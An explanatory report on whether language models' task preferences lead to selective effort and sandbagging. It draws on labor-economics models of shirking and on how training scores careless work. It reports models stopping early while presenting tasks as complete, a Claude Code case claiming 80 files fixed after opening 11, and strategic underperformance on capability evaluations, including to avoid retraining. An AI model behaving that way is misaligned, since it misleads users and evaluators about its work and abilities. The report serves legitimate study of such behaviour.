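# Could task preferences in AI systems produce selective effort and sandbagging?

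## What task preference, effort and sandbagging mean for a language model

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in response to requests. Many now also work as agents that open files, run programs and search the web over many steps with little supervision. When researchers offer these models a choice of tasks, the models pick some kinds far more often than others. It is harder to tell whether they also do worse work on the tasks they tend to pass over.

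Suppose a model would rather explain a concept than alphabetize a long list of words, but someone gives it only the list. It returns the list with a dozen words missing and two stretches out of order, though its explanations are usually good. An office worker who hated filing might hand in similar work. This example is invented, but it draws on *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which found that models tend to prefer the shorter version of tedious tasks such as alphabetizing, and that they favor questions asking them to explain a concept. The study did not compare those two tasks with each other or score the sorted lists.

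The model may have got the list wrong because it can't reliably sort that many words, or because it learned in training that a list that looks sorted is good enough. It may also put less work into the kinds of task it avoids, or it may have made the mistakes on purpose. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know roughly how a model learns to do a task and what "effort" could mean for a program.

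### Training and effort

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's guide *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a line of code that begins "const x = await". A well-trained model assigns a high probability to "fetch" as the next token and almost none to "banana". The model writes answers by repeating this step, one token at a time.

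The model is then trained on graded tasks. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the basic loop. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model or a program that checks the answer. Training affects effort mostly indirectly, through the score. It tends to reinforce checking the list twice if that raises the score, but not if the scorer never notices a missing word.

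For a model, effort has to mean something observable, namely the work it puts into a task it is able to do. Some of that work is reasoning. OpenAI's developer documentation describes reasoning tokens, which a model generates before its answer to break a problem down and consider several approaches. Users don't see these tokens but are billed for them, and they can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Other work includes making tool calls (such as opening a file or running a test), checking its own output, and completing every item in the task. For example, a model sorting a list of words could sort them in batches, merge the batches and count the words at the end, or it could write out a plausible order in one pass and stop.

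Researchers measure effort through proxies. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge's rating of "effort and engagement" and the length of the response in tokens. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of the requested parts appear in the answer, so an answer with five of eight requested items has a shortfall of three.

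Proxies for effort do not always agree. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna with reasoning switched off and on a low reasoning setting, using only tasks that the model solved both ways. With reasoning off, it averaged 21.5 calls per task, against 5.4 on the low setting, and cost 4.58 times as much. Switching reasoning off therefore reduced effort as measured by reasoning tokens but raised it about fourfold as measured by steps.

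### The effort setting and the effort supplied

That low setting causes confusion because companies also use the word "effort" for a control they give customers. A user or developer picks a level, typically between "low" and "max", before the model starts. According to Anthropic's guide, the model receives the level as an input alongside the prompt, and it learned during training how to behave at each level. The level affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads and how much it verifies, but it does not fix the amount. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls the setting "soft guidance" and explains that at every level the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. OpenAI likewise says its models spend fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, whatever the setting.

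Researchers disagree about how tightly the effort setting controls a model's work. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six kinds of reasoning problem at three effort levels. On arithmetic, the number of reasoning tokens barely changed between low and high effort. The ranking of the six tasks by token use was the same at every level. They concluded that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training had already fixed how the models divide their tokens among tasks.

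Sun and colleagues studied eight newer models, partly on long programming jobs, and found that the effort setting acted more like a multiplier on usage. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, raising the setting increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and the average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4. Claude Sonnet 5 roughly tripled its spending on terminal tasks that it could also solve at the lowest levels, which fits poorly with Anthropic's assurance that Claude generally won't inflate its usage on simple tasks at higher levels. The two studies may differ because the other one used short puzzles, which leave little room for extra files and tests.

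More effort did not reliably improve the results, either. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort setting from "high" to the next level, it solved five terminal tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had solved. They ran each task only once per setting, so some of these changes are due to chance.

If the user chose a low effort setting, that setting may explain the badly sorted list. Testing whether a model works less on some tasks than on others therefore requires holding the setting constant and comparing how much work the model does on each task.

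### Preference without feeling

A task preference here is a stable disposition to choose one task over another when both are on offer. A dispreferred task is one that the model tends not to choose when it has an alternative. Wang and colleagues use the word "preference" descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences. The definition doesn't require a model to find a task such as alphabetizing unpleasant, or to experience anything at all.

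A model's preferences can be stated or revealed, depending on how a researcher measures them. A stated preference is the model's answer to a question about which task it would choose. A revealed preference is the task it chooses when it must then do that task. Economists draw the same distinction for people, whose statements and choices often differ.

Both forms of preference concern how a model chooses between tasks, but most users give it no choice and simply ask for a task such as alphabetizing a list. A model could avoid alphabetizing whenever it has a choice and still do it flawlessly when given no alternative. It could also show no preference and alphabetize badly.

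### Five causes of a poor result

The simplest explanation for the bad list is that the model lacks the skill, at least at that length. In that case, the errors stay roughly the same when it reasons for longer or gets clearer instructions. Anthropic's guide gives programmers a rough test for whether a model didn't know enough or didn't try hard enough. It recommends a more capable model if the model had all the context, clearly tried and still failed, and more effort if the model skipped a file or never ran the tests.

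Open refusal is the easiest cause to recognize, because the user knows about it. The model declines, or it sorts the first fifty words and says that it has stopped there. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals separately from the quality of completed work, which is sensible because how often a model refuses jobs is weak evidence of how it does the ones it accepts.

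A learned shortcut is a habit that scored well in training but works badly in use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stopping early on large tasks, skipping the trickier parts and presenting the result as complete. Making a task look finished without doing what was asked is also called task gaming. The essay attributes this behavior mainly to poor grading of work that is hard to check, not to intentional sabotage. Pressure to be brief can have a similar effect. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Fortune that developers train models to be concise because long answers cost more, and that models quietly start doing less than they were asked when developers push this too far (Nolan 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). A shortcut can be recognized because it becomes more likely as jobs get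 longer and checking gets weaker. It should appear on tasks the model readily chooses as well as on those it avoids.

Selective effort means less effort on some tasks than on others of equal difficulty, whatever the reason, and a shortcut can produce it. This report concerns a narrower case, in which effort falls because the model disprefers the task. If preference is the cause, effort should track the model's own ranking of tasks when difficulty, length, checking and the effort setting all stay the same. This requires no plan or concealment. Preferences and shortcuts are hard to tell apart in a task such as alphabetizing two hundred words, which is tedious, long and dull to check. Either could produce much the same bad list, so separating them takes purpose-built tests.

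In deliberate sandbagging, a model performs below its ability on purpose. The shortfall should depend on what the model stands to gain from it, and sometimes it also leaves a statistical trace. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows one such trace from the tests neuropsychologists use to catch faked impairment. On a test with two options per question, a person who doesn't know the answers gets about half of them right, so a person who scores well under half must know the answers and be avoiding them. But the absence of this trace proves little, because small models told to underperform drifted toward one answer position instead of avoiding the correct answers.

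### Where the term sandbagging comes from

In *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging in AI evaluation as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation." *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming in AI, credits a paper by the same group with coining the term, but the 2024 post lists earlier uses. For example, Ethan Perez and colleagues used it in 2022 to describe models that give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to judge the answers.

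In the definition, "strategic" means that the model, or its developer, underperforms because it believes it will benefit, which rules out accidents. A hypothetical example in the post is a model that repeats the wrong answers of weaker models because its training data happened to include them. This model underperforms, but it isn't sandbagging. A developer that trains its model to fail a regulator's test is sandbagging, and the post compares this to Volkswagen fitting its diesel cars with devices that cut emissions only during testing.

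"Underperformance" means a result significantly below what the model can do under the best available elicitation, which tries to draw out its full ability through prompting or further training. This standard is hard to apply in practice because further training can also teach the model a skill it lacked. "Evaluation" restricts sandbagging to tests of capability. Van der Weij and colleagues deliberately excluded everyday use, partly to keep the concept clear, but granted that others could plausibly apply the word there.

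A model that ruins someone's word list on purpose therefore falls outside the 2024 definition. It fits a broader one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which the post quotes: "Intentionally performing at a lower level than you're capable of." The broader definition is the useful one for questions about ordinary work, provided that it is applied only when the model underperforms on purpose.

It is easy to use the word "sandbagging" too loosely. *Lessons from a Chimp* points out that in the paper it credits with the term, the experimenters instructed the model to give wrong answers on dangerous subjects. This shows that the model can underperform when told to, but it does not show whether the model would do so unprompted because of a preference of its own.

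### A chain of four claims

The suspicion that a model slacks off on purpose when it gets a job it would not have chosen bundles together four claims:

1. The model has stable task preferences.
2. Those preferences change how much effort it supplies when it has no choice of task.
3. The change is large enough to matter for the quality of the work.
4. The model does this deliberately.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. Wang and colleagues' experiments concern the first claim, and they mention reduced effort on dispreferred tasks only as a possibility. Slama and colleagues argue that preference-driven behavior may be necessary for sandbagging, since a model cannot pursue a goal strategically if its preferences do not influence what it does. That seems right if "preference" is taken broadly. But a model could also sandbag for reasons unrelated to the task, such as avoiding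 retraining, so disproving the second claim would rule out only sandbagging that stems from reluctance to do the task.

The first three claims matter most to users. Nolan relates a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to examine and fix. It reported that all 80 were done but had opened only 11. Whatever the cause, the user needed those files fixed and would have had trouble noticing the problem without rechecking the work. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economic term for a good whose buyers see the outcome but cannot tell how much of what they paid for was necessary. If models did put less effort into tasks they disprefer, tedious work would suffer, and that is a large part of what people want to hand over.

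People who evaluate dangerous capabilities have more reason to care about the fourth claim. Companies and governments use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) warns that a model that hides its abilities could be deployed with too few. A score that understates a model's abilities is misleading whatever the cause. The paper notes that careless training can also instill hidden underperformance, for example through a shallow attempt to make a model unlearn something dangerous. But if a model is merely careless, there is no reason for its carelessness to be greatest on the tests that could lead to restrictions on it.

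Safety research is exposed to both problems. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the technical work to make later systems safe, and Redwood Research argues that a model with goals of its own would have an incentive to do that work badly. The milder problem, low effort, may already exist. Redwood Research reports in an essay that current models seem to "barely try at all" on conceptual and written work that no program can check, and much safety research is work of that kind.

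## What labor economics says about workers who dislike a task

Economists call it shirking when a worker puts in less effort than agreed in a job where effort is hard to observe. They developed most of the theory to explain wages, contracts and unemployment, but its equations also show what must be true of a worker before disliking a task leads to worse work. Those conditions are useful when comparing a careless language model to a bored employee.

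### One worker, one task

Imagine a clerk who sorts records and chooses how much effort, e, to put in. The employer checks the work with probability m and pays a reward of b for each unit of effort that a check confirms. The clerk dislikes the task by an amount d per unit of effort, and also gets tired. The clerk's net gain is

m·b·e − d·e − e²/2

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the dislike, which grows in proportion to effort. The third is tiredness, which grows faster, since the first unit of effort adds 0.5 and the tenth adds 9.5.

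A little more effort brings in m·b per unit and costs d + e. The clerk does best by adding effort until the two are equal, at e = m·b − d. If the dislike outweighs the expected reward from the start, the clerk does nothing. The best choice, written e*, is therefore

e* = max(0, m·b − d)

Suppose the reward is 10 and the employer checks 80 percent of the work, so the expected reward is 8 per unit. A clerk who mildly dislikes the task (d = 1) supplies 7 units of effort, and one who strongly dislikes it (d = 5) supplies 3. If the employer cuts checking to 40 percent, the expected reward falls to 4, and the first clerk supplies 3 units and the second none. The clerks are equally able, so the difference in their effort is selective effort in its simplest form.

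When nobody is checking, effort falls to zero on the strongly disliked task and by a little over half on the mildly disliked one, so the proportional drop is larger for the strongly disliked task. In units, though, its drop is smaller (3 against 4), and the gap between the tasks shrinks from 4 to 3 because effort can't fall below zero. A different cost curve would give a different answer. Anyone who tests whether dislike and weak checking reinforce each other should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results.

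Checks and rewards can substitute for each other because only their product matters. If the employer checks 40 percent of the work but doubles the reward to 20, the two clerks go back to 7 and 3 units. The dislike can also be negative. A clerk who enjoys sorting (d = −2) supplies 2 units for no reward.

In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) fitted an equation much like this one to data from 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and everyone received a flat dollar. The equation replaces the dislike term with a positive term for whatever makes people work without extra pay, such as a sense of duty or the fun of the challenge. They needed this term because workers with no pay per press still pressed the keys.

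Paying one cent per hundred presses raised effort by 33 percent, and paying ten times as much raised it by only another 7 percent. With the clerk's tiredness term, the higher rate would have raised effort to more than four times the unpaid level. People can press only so fast, so the clerk's numbers indicate the direction of an effect but give a poor estimate of its size.

Piece rates have also raised output in ordinary jobs. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied the Safelite Glass Corporation, which replaces car windshields, when it began paying workers by the piece. Output per worker rose by 44 percent, and profits also increased. The 44 percent figure may overstate the change in effort, because the theory predicts that piece rates also attract more able workers.

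Both studies are good evidence that rewards matter, but neither varied how much people disliked the work, so the effect of that dislike remains an assumption.

### Effort that nobody sees

In many jobs the employer can't check a worker's effort and sees only the result, which depends partly on luck. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best contract for that situation. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when one person's hidden actions affect someone else.

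In Holmstrom's analysis, a principal owns the outcome and an agent does the work. If the agent's pay doesn't depend on the outcome, the agent has no reason to make an effort. If it does, the agent can lose money through bad luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that risk. The best contract is a compromise, and Holmstrom proved that it is worse than the one they could sign if the principal could observe effort. This result depends on risk aversion, because an agent who didn't mind risk could pay the principal a fixed fee, keep the whole outcome, and have a full incentive to work.

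One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. In his numerical version, if the owner could observe the effort, the best contract would require 1 unit of it and pay a flat 1/4. If the owner sees only the running time, x, the repairman puts in half as much effort under the best contract. That contract pays (1/4 + x/2)², so a careful repairman with bad luck earns as little as a careless one. The pay is 1/16 if the machine breaks at once and 1/4 if it lasts the average time of 1/2.

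More information makes this less unfair and gets more work done. Holmstrom showed that any extra signal, however noisy, can benefit both sides if it provides information about effort that the outcome does not, so even casual supervision is enough. In a second version of the example, the machine can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control. An owner who can find out which part failed should pay the repairman more when it was the one he couldn't control.

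He adds in a footnote that if a check reveals effort exactly and penalties can be very high, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough. The same is true of the clerk's equation, where a 1 percent chance of a check with a reward of 800 gives the same expected reward, 8, as an 80 percent chance with a reward of 10. Rare checks therefore work only if the worker knows they have something large to gain or lose.

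Workers differ in how they respond to monitoring. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied the rate of monitoring at a company while its employees did their normal jobs. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the company was a US telemarketing firm, and the study covered 768 employees who phoned potential donors. A significant fraction of them cheated more when checks became rarer, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change at all.

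The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that the employees who took advantage tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. The best predictor it reports is therefore an attitude toward the employer, and the study provides little evidence about dislike of the task. The study does show that an average response can hide two quite different groups.

### Dismissal and the wage it requires

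Many employees get a fixed wage and risk their job if they slack, instead of earning a reward for each unit of checked work. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked how high that wage must be. In their model a worker either works at a required level or does nothing. Doing nothing saves the effort but gives the firm a chance to catch and fire the worker. People choose to work only if

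w ≥ rV + e(r + b + q)/q

This is the no-shirking condition, and its symbols mean the following:

- w is the wage.
- e is the required effort, measured by what it costs the worker.
- q is the detection rate, the chance per unit of time that the firm catches someone who shirks.
- b is the job-separation rate, the chance per unit of time that a worker leaves the job for reasons unrelated to effort, such as moving away. It has nothing to do with the clerk's reward.
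- r is the discount rate, which says how much less the worker values future gains than present ones.
- V is the value of being unemployed, meaning everything a person now out of work can expect over a lifetime, including benefits and later jobs. Multiplying it by r turns it into a yearly amount.

The no-shirking condition comes from comparing the lifetime value of a job to someone who works, H, with the value of the same job to someone who shirks, S. The worker gets the wage w minus the cost of effort e and faces the ordinary risk b of losing the job, so rH = w − e + b(V − H). The shirker keeps the whole wage but faces a higher risk, b + q, so rS = w + (b + q)(V − S). Solving for H and S and requiring H to be at least as large as S gives the condition.

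The right-hand side is easier to read as rV + e + e(r + b)/q. The wage has to cover what the worker could expect outside the job (rV), the effort (e), and a premium that makes the job worth keeping (e(r + b)/q). Only the premium depends on detection.

Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year, with rV = 20, r = 0.05 and b = 0.15. The table shows the required wage for an ordinary task that costs the worker 10 and for a disliked task that costs 15.

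| Detection rate q, per year | Average time before the firm catches a shirker | Required wage, ordinary task | Required wage, disliked task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 32 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 34 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 40 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 50 | 65 |

The premium doubles each time the detection rate halves. The extra pay needed for the disliked task also rises as detection gets rarer, from 6 at the top of the table to 15 at the bottom. Dislike and weak checking therefore reinforce each other here, unlike in the clerk's case. If the firm pays 50 for either task, the worker does both at a detection rate of 0.2, but at 0.1 the worker does the ordinary task and shirks on the disliked one.

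The threat of dismissal can't prevent shirking at any wage if fired workers can immediately find equally good jobs. Shapiro and Stiglitz concluded that some unemployment is unavoidable when firms can't monitor workers perfectly, because it makes losing a job costly.

In the lecture notes *Efficiency Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) restates the condition for a whole economy as w ≥ z + e + (r + bN/(N − L))·e/q, where z is the unemployment benefit, N the number of workers and L the number with jobs. With a benefit of 10, the ordinary task and a detection rate of 1, the required wage is 35.5 when 10% of workers are unemployed and 50.5 when 5% are. The required wage grows without limit as unemployment approaches zero.

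Firms could also discipline workers by taking a deposit that a worker loses for shirking, but then the firm would have a reason to accuse honest workers and keep the money. Moving costs, the loss of job-specific skills and a bad reputation make dismissal painful even at full employment. Shapiro and Stiglitz left reputation out of their main model by assuming that all workers are identical, so that being fired carries no stigma, but they accepted that reputation could be an effective incentive. For reputation to work, a later employer must be able to recognize the worker and learn what happened in the earlier job.

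### Paying for what is easy to measure

Most jobs include several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

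Suppose a teacher puts effort e1 into the skills on the test and e2 into everything the test misses. A simple cost that captures the conflict is

(e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2

The number k measures how much the two kinds of work compete. If k is zero, effort on one leaves the cost of the other unchanged. If k is positive, every hour of drilling makes it harder to do the rest as well. Now let the school pay a bonus of p per unit of e1, and let the teacher get a personal satisfaction of s from each unit of e2. The teacher adds effort of each kind until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

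p = e1 + k·e2

s = e2 + k·e1

Solving the two equations gives e1 = (p − k·s)/(1 − k²) and e2 = (s − k·p)/(1 − k²), as long as k is below 1 and neither answer is negative. The second formula subtracts k·p, so when k is positive, a higher bonus for measured work reduces unmeasured work.

With k = 0.5 and s = 6, a bonus of 6 produces 4 units each of drilling and other teaching. A bonus of 9 produces 8 units of drilling and 2 of other teaching, and a bonus of 12 produces 12 units of drilling and no other teaching. Total effort rises throughout and measured effort triples, so a school that looked only at test scores would be pleased. If students need both kinds of teaching, so that the value of the work is e1 times e2, the best bonus is 7.5, and the value falls to zero at a bonus of 12.

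In this setting, dislike of the unmeasured part of the job can increase measured effort. If the bonus stays at 6 and the teacher's satisfaction from the unmeasured part drops from 6 to 4.5, unmeasured effort falls from 4 to 2, while measured effort, the only number anyone records, rises from 4 to 5. An effort proxy for a language model, such as answer length, could mislead in the same way if the model wrote more and checked less.

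When k equals 1, the cost depends only on total effort, and the worker puts all of it into whichever task pays more at the margin. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on this case, using the example of a builder who renovates homes. The client can easily measure the builder's punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If those qualities are essential, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

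Holmstrom and Milgrom get that result by assuming that people enjoy working up to some limit and, within it, will divide their time as the client prefers. A builder who disliked every minute of work would do nothing under a fixed price. So the usual advice to weaken incentives when quality is hard to measure depends on the worker being willing to do some of the unmeasured work anyway.

The evidence that rewarding one task can lead workers to neglect others is suggestive, but it comes from existing examples and not from a new test. Franchisees at fast-food chains such as McDonald's keep at least 90 percent of sales, whereas managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. The theory accounts for this difference because a franchisee gains from keeping the restaurant in good condition, but a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. In another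 example, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to the statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own rating. The same behavior in a language model would count as task gaming.

When nobody can measure the neglected task, the employer can cut the reward for the measured one or assign the two to different workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and giving the rest to somebody else.

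### When a reward backfires

In every calculation so far, raising the reward for a task has never reduced the effort spent on it. Psychologists have long doubted that this holds for people who already want to do the task. They distinguish extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards and punishments, from intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Economists call it crowding out when extrinsic motivation weakens intrinsic motivation.

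*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) reports the best-known economic experiment on the subject. The researchers gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a test much like an IQ test, chosen so that the score would depend mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels for taking part. One group of 40 got nothing more, and three other groups of 40 got an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer.

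| Pay per correct answer | Average correct answers out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The students with the tiny payment did worse than those with none. The evidence for this difference is weaker than its fame suggests, with a p-value of 0.0875, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Much of the difference came from students who barely tried. Excluding students who scored below 16, the averages were 33.1 for no pay and 30.7 for the tiny payment, a gap that chance could easily explain.

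A second experiment gave a similar result outside the laboratory. High-school students went door to door in pairs to collect money for charity, with 30 pairs in each of three groups. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, pairs who kept 1 percent collected 154, and pairs who kept 10 percent collected 219. The p-value for the drop from no payment to 1 percent was again just under 0.1.

Individual differences were larger than the effect of pay. In a reanalysis of the test experiment quoted by Decision Science News, Ondrej Rydval and Andreas Ortmann found that the median scores of any two pay groups differed by at most 13 correct answers. Within the group that earned 1 shekel, the gap between the bottom quarter and the top quarter was also 13 answers, and the gap between the worst and best students was 34.

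Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that mentioning money changes what people think they are taking part in. A student offered no money may see the test as a challenge or a favor, while one offered 0.1 shekel compares the payment with the effort and decides the payment is too small.

Another explanation is that workers take the offer as a sign that the task is unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, consider an employer who knows how unpleasant a task is and a worker who has only a rough idea. The worker takes the job if θ(v + b) is at least as large as its expected cost, where θ is the chance of success, v is what success is worth to the worker without the bonus, and b is now a bonus for success.

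Suppose success is certain, v is 6, and the worker expects a cost of 5. This worker would do the task without a bonus. If the employer offers a bonus of 4, the worker may take it as a sign that the task is unpleasant and raise the cost estimate to 9. The worker still accepts, because the total gain is now 10. But if the employer offers no bonus the next time, the gain is only 6 against an expected cost of 9, and the worker declines.

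Bénabou and Tirole prove a general version of this. When the employer chooses the bonus sensibly, a higher bonus increases effort while it lasts but makes the task look less attractive, which reduces motivation later. This result requires that the employer know something the worker doesn't and be more inclined to offer a reward when the task is bad or the worker is weak. Without the second condition, a reward can even strengthen intrinsic motivation.

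Ordinary workplace data can make bonuses look less effective than they are. If employers offer the largest bonuses for the most unpleasant tasks, large bonuses will tend to coincide with poor effort even where they improve it.

The theory does not predict an immediate drop like the one in Haifa if the person who sets the pay understands its effect. Most people apparently don't. When Gneezy and Rustichini let 53 other students decide whether to pay a test-taker 0.1 shekel per answer out of their own earnings, 46 chose to pay. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) consider both the bad-news explanation and a rival account based on incomplete contracts plausible for the original result.

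The largest of these experiments found no crowding out. DellaVigna and Pope offered one group a tenth of a cent per hundred key presses, and its members worked 24 percent harder than people with no piece rate. The 208 academic experts they surveyed had predicted a 12 percent drop on average. Each group had over 500 people, so this estimate deserves more weight than one from groups of 40. The tasks may also explain the difference in results. Everyone knows what pressing two keys is like, so people learn nothing about the task from the offer, and few would do it for fun. Small payments can probably reduce effort when people would have worked willingly without them, but the evidence does not support a general rule.

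### How much of this carries over to a language model

A task preference could correspond to the clerk's dislike, if it affects effort at all, and the grading of attempts in training to checks and rewards. Training differs from employment mainly in timing. The clerk anticipates a reward and decides how hard to work, whereas training changes the language model after each attempt.

A trained model might therefore behave as if it had a high d without weighing anything up, so the equations are more useful for predicting its behavior than for explaining it. If a language model shirked like the clerk, it would put even less effort into dispreferred tasks when it had reason to expect fewer checks. If it behaved like the teacher, it would first reduce its effort on the parts of the work that nobody scores.

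The theory of dismissal applies least well to AI systems, because it assumes a worker who remains the same person from one job to the next and has something to lose. The table lists the assumptions behind the models of human workers.

| Assumption about the worker | Closest counterpart in a language model | Where nothing corresponds |
|---|---|---|
| Effort has a cost | Training that favors short answers can discourage long work much as a cost would. A task preference might do so for particular tasks. | The user or developer pays for extra tokens, and the model does not. A new conversation starts without tiredness from the last one. |
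| Pay rewards effort | Scores in training make the behavior that earned them more likely. Researchers have also tried promising rewards to models. | A model in ordinary use receives no wage, and a good answer usually earns it nothing that it could keep or spend. |
| Dismissal hurts | A user can switch to another model, and a developer can retrain or retire one. This could act as a threat only if the model foresaw it and tended to avoid it. | A conversation ends whether the work was good or bad, so there is usually no job to protect and no wage premium to lose. |
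| There is an outside option | In a choice experiment, the model can take the other task. Elsewhere it may be able to refuse. | No unemployment benefit or rival employer awaits a model that stops working, so V in the no-shirking condition has no obvious value. |
| Memory links one job to the next | Some products save notes between conversations, and further training can carry the effects of past work forward. | Without saved notes, a model can't recall an unpaid bonus or protect a personal record. A reputation for poor work attaches to the product and its developer. |

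## Whether training leaves a model room to withhold effort

An employer has to take a worker's tastes as they are. The clerk in the equations still dislikes sorting after a year of bonuses, and sorts less as soon as the inspections stop. Training, however, changes the model itself. If careless sorting keeps scoring badly, the model should learn to sort carefully out of habit, even when nobody will look at the list. This is a good reason to doubt that models shirk, but its strength depends on how well the grader can tell careful work from careless work.

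### How scoring weeds out careless work

Suppose a model in training tries four times to alphabetize a list. Twice it works through every word, and twice it skips some. A program scores the complete lists 1 and the incomplete ones 0. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used training method, subtracts the group's average (0.5) from each score and divides by the spread of the scores (here also 0.5). The complete lists get +1 and the incomplete ones −1, so incomplete lists become rare after many rounds of training.

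This calculation doesn't depend on why the model was careless, so a model that skips words because it prefers not to sort them gets the same correction as one that skips them out of habit.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare the process to natural selection and work out how bad a grader can be before it fails. They define J as the chance that a good answer passes minus the chance that a bad one does. If p is the share of bad answers, then in their model

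rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the scores. Only J can be negative, so bad answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. In an experiment that corrupted the scores of a small model learning to write Python, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. If J is positive, a noisy grader slows learning but does not change the end result.

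Training can therefore work despite a lot of random grading error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems and reversed the grader's verdicts on randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the average result was within one percentage point of the result with a correct grader, though given the uncertainty the loss could be almost three points. The grader with reversed verdicts still has a J of 0.6, because good answers pass 80 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent.

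A grader that passes every complete list and 95 percent of careless ones has a J of only 0.05. All its errors favor the careless model. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with AI judges, though they did not study a grader with a lasting blind spot of this kind. The model's best score was 0.90 with real tests, 0.87 with a larger judge and 0.70 with a smaller one. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates, so the comparison mainly shows that a weak judge can lower the model's score.

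### A price on effort

So far, effort has cost the model nothing. Under ordinary scoring, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer of 50 tokens earns the same as a correct answer of 2,000. Models trained this way tend to become long-winded, and long answers are expensive to produce. Many developers therefore subtract a length penalty. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the simplest version, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores

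1 − γL

where L is the number of tokens and γ is a small charge per token. This is the nearest thing in training to the clerk's cost of effort.

Suppose γ is 0.0001 and a careful sort takes 1,000 tokens. Full effort then earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. A half-done list is so short that its penalty is negligible, so it earns 1 if the grader misses the gaps and 0 otherwise.

| Share of half-done lists the grader catches | Average score, half-done | Score, full effort | What training favors |
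|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Half-done work |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | Full effort |

The break-even point is where the chance of getting caught equals the penalty. In Rad and colleagues' terms, J now has to exceed 0.10 instead of zero.

Suppose the same model trains on two tasks that take equally long, writing explanations and sorting lists. The grader catches 20 percent of half-done explanations but only 5 percent of half-done lists, because it skims the lists. The model learns to finish its explanations and skimp on its lists, which is selective effort that no preference produced. If the model also happened to choose explanations whenever it had a choice, an observer could easily blame the bad lists on reluctance.

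Longer tasks need a grader that catches a larger share of half-done work. If a longer list takes 2,000 tokens to sort properly, the penalty rises to 0.20, and a grader that catches 20 percent of half-done lists only just offsets it.

Training can remove useful work even when the grader is perfect. Suppose a final recheck fixes an error in one list out of twenty but adds a token penalty of 0.10. The model scores 0.95 on average without the recheck and 0.90 with it, so training removes the recheck, although many users would gladly have paid for the extra tokens.

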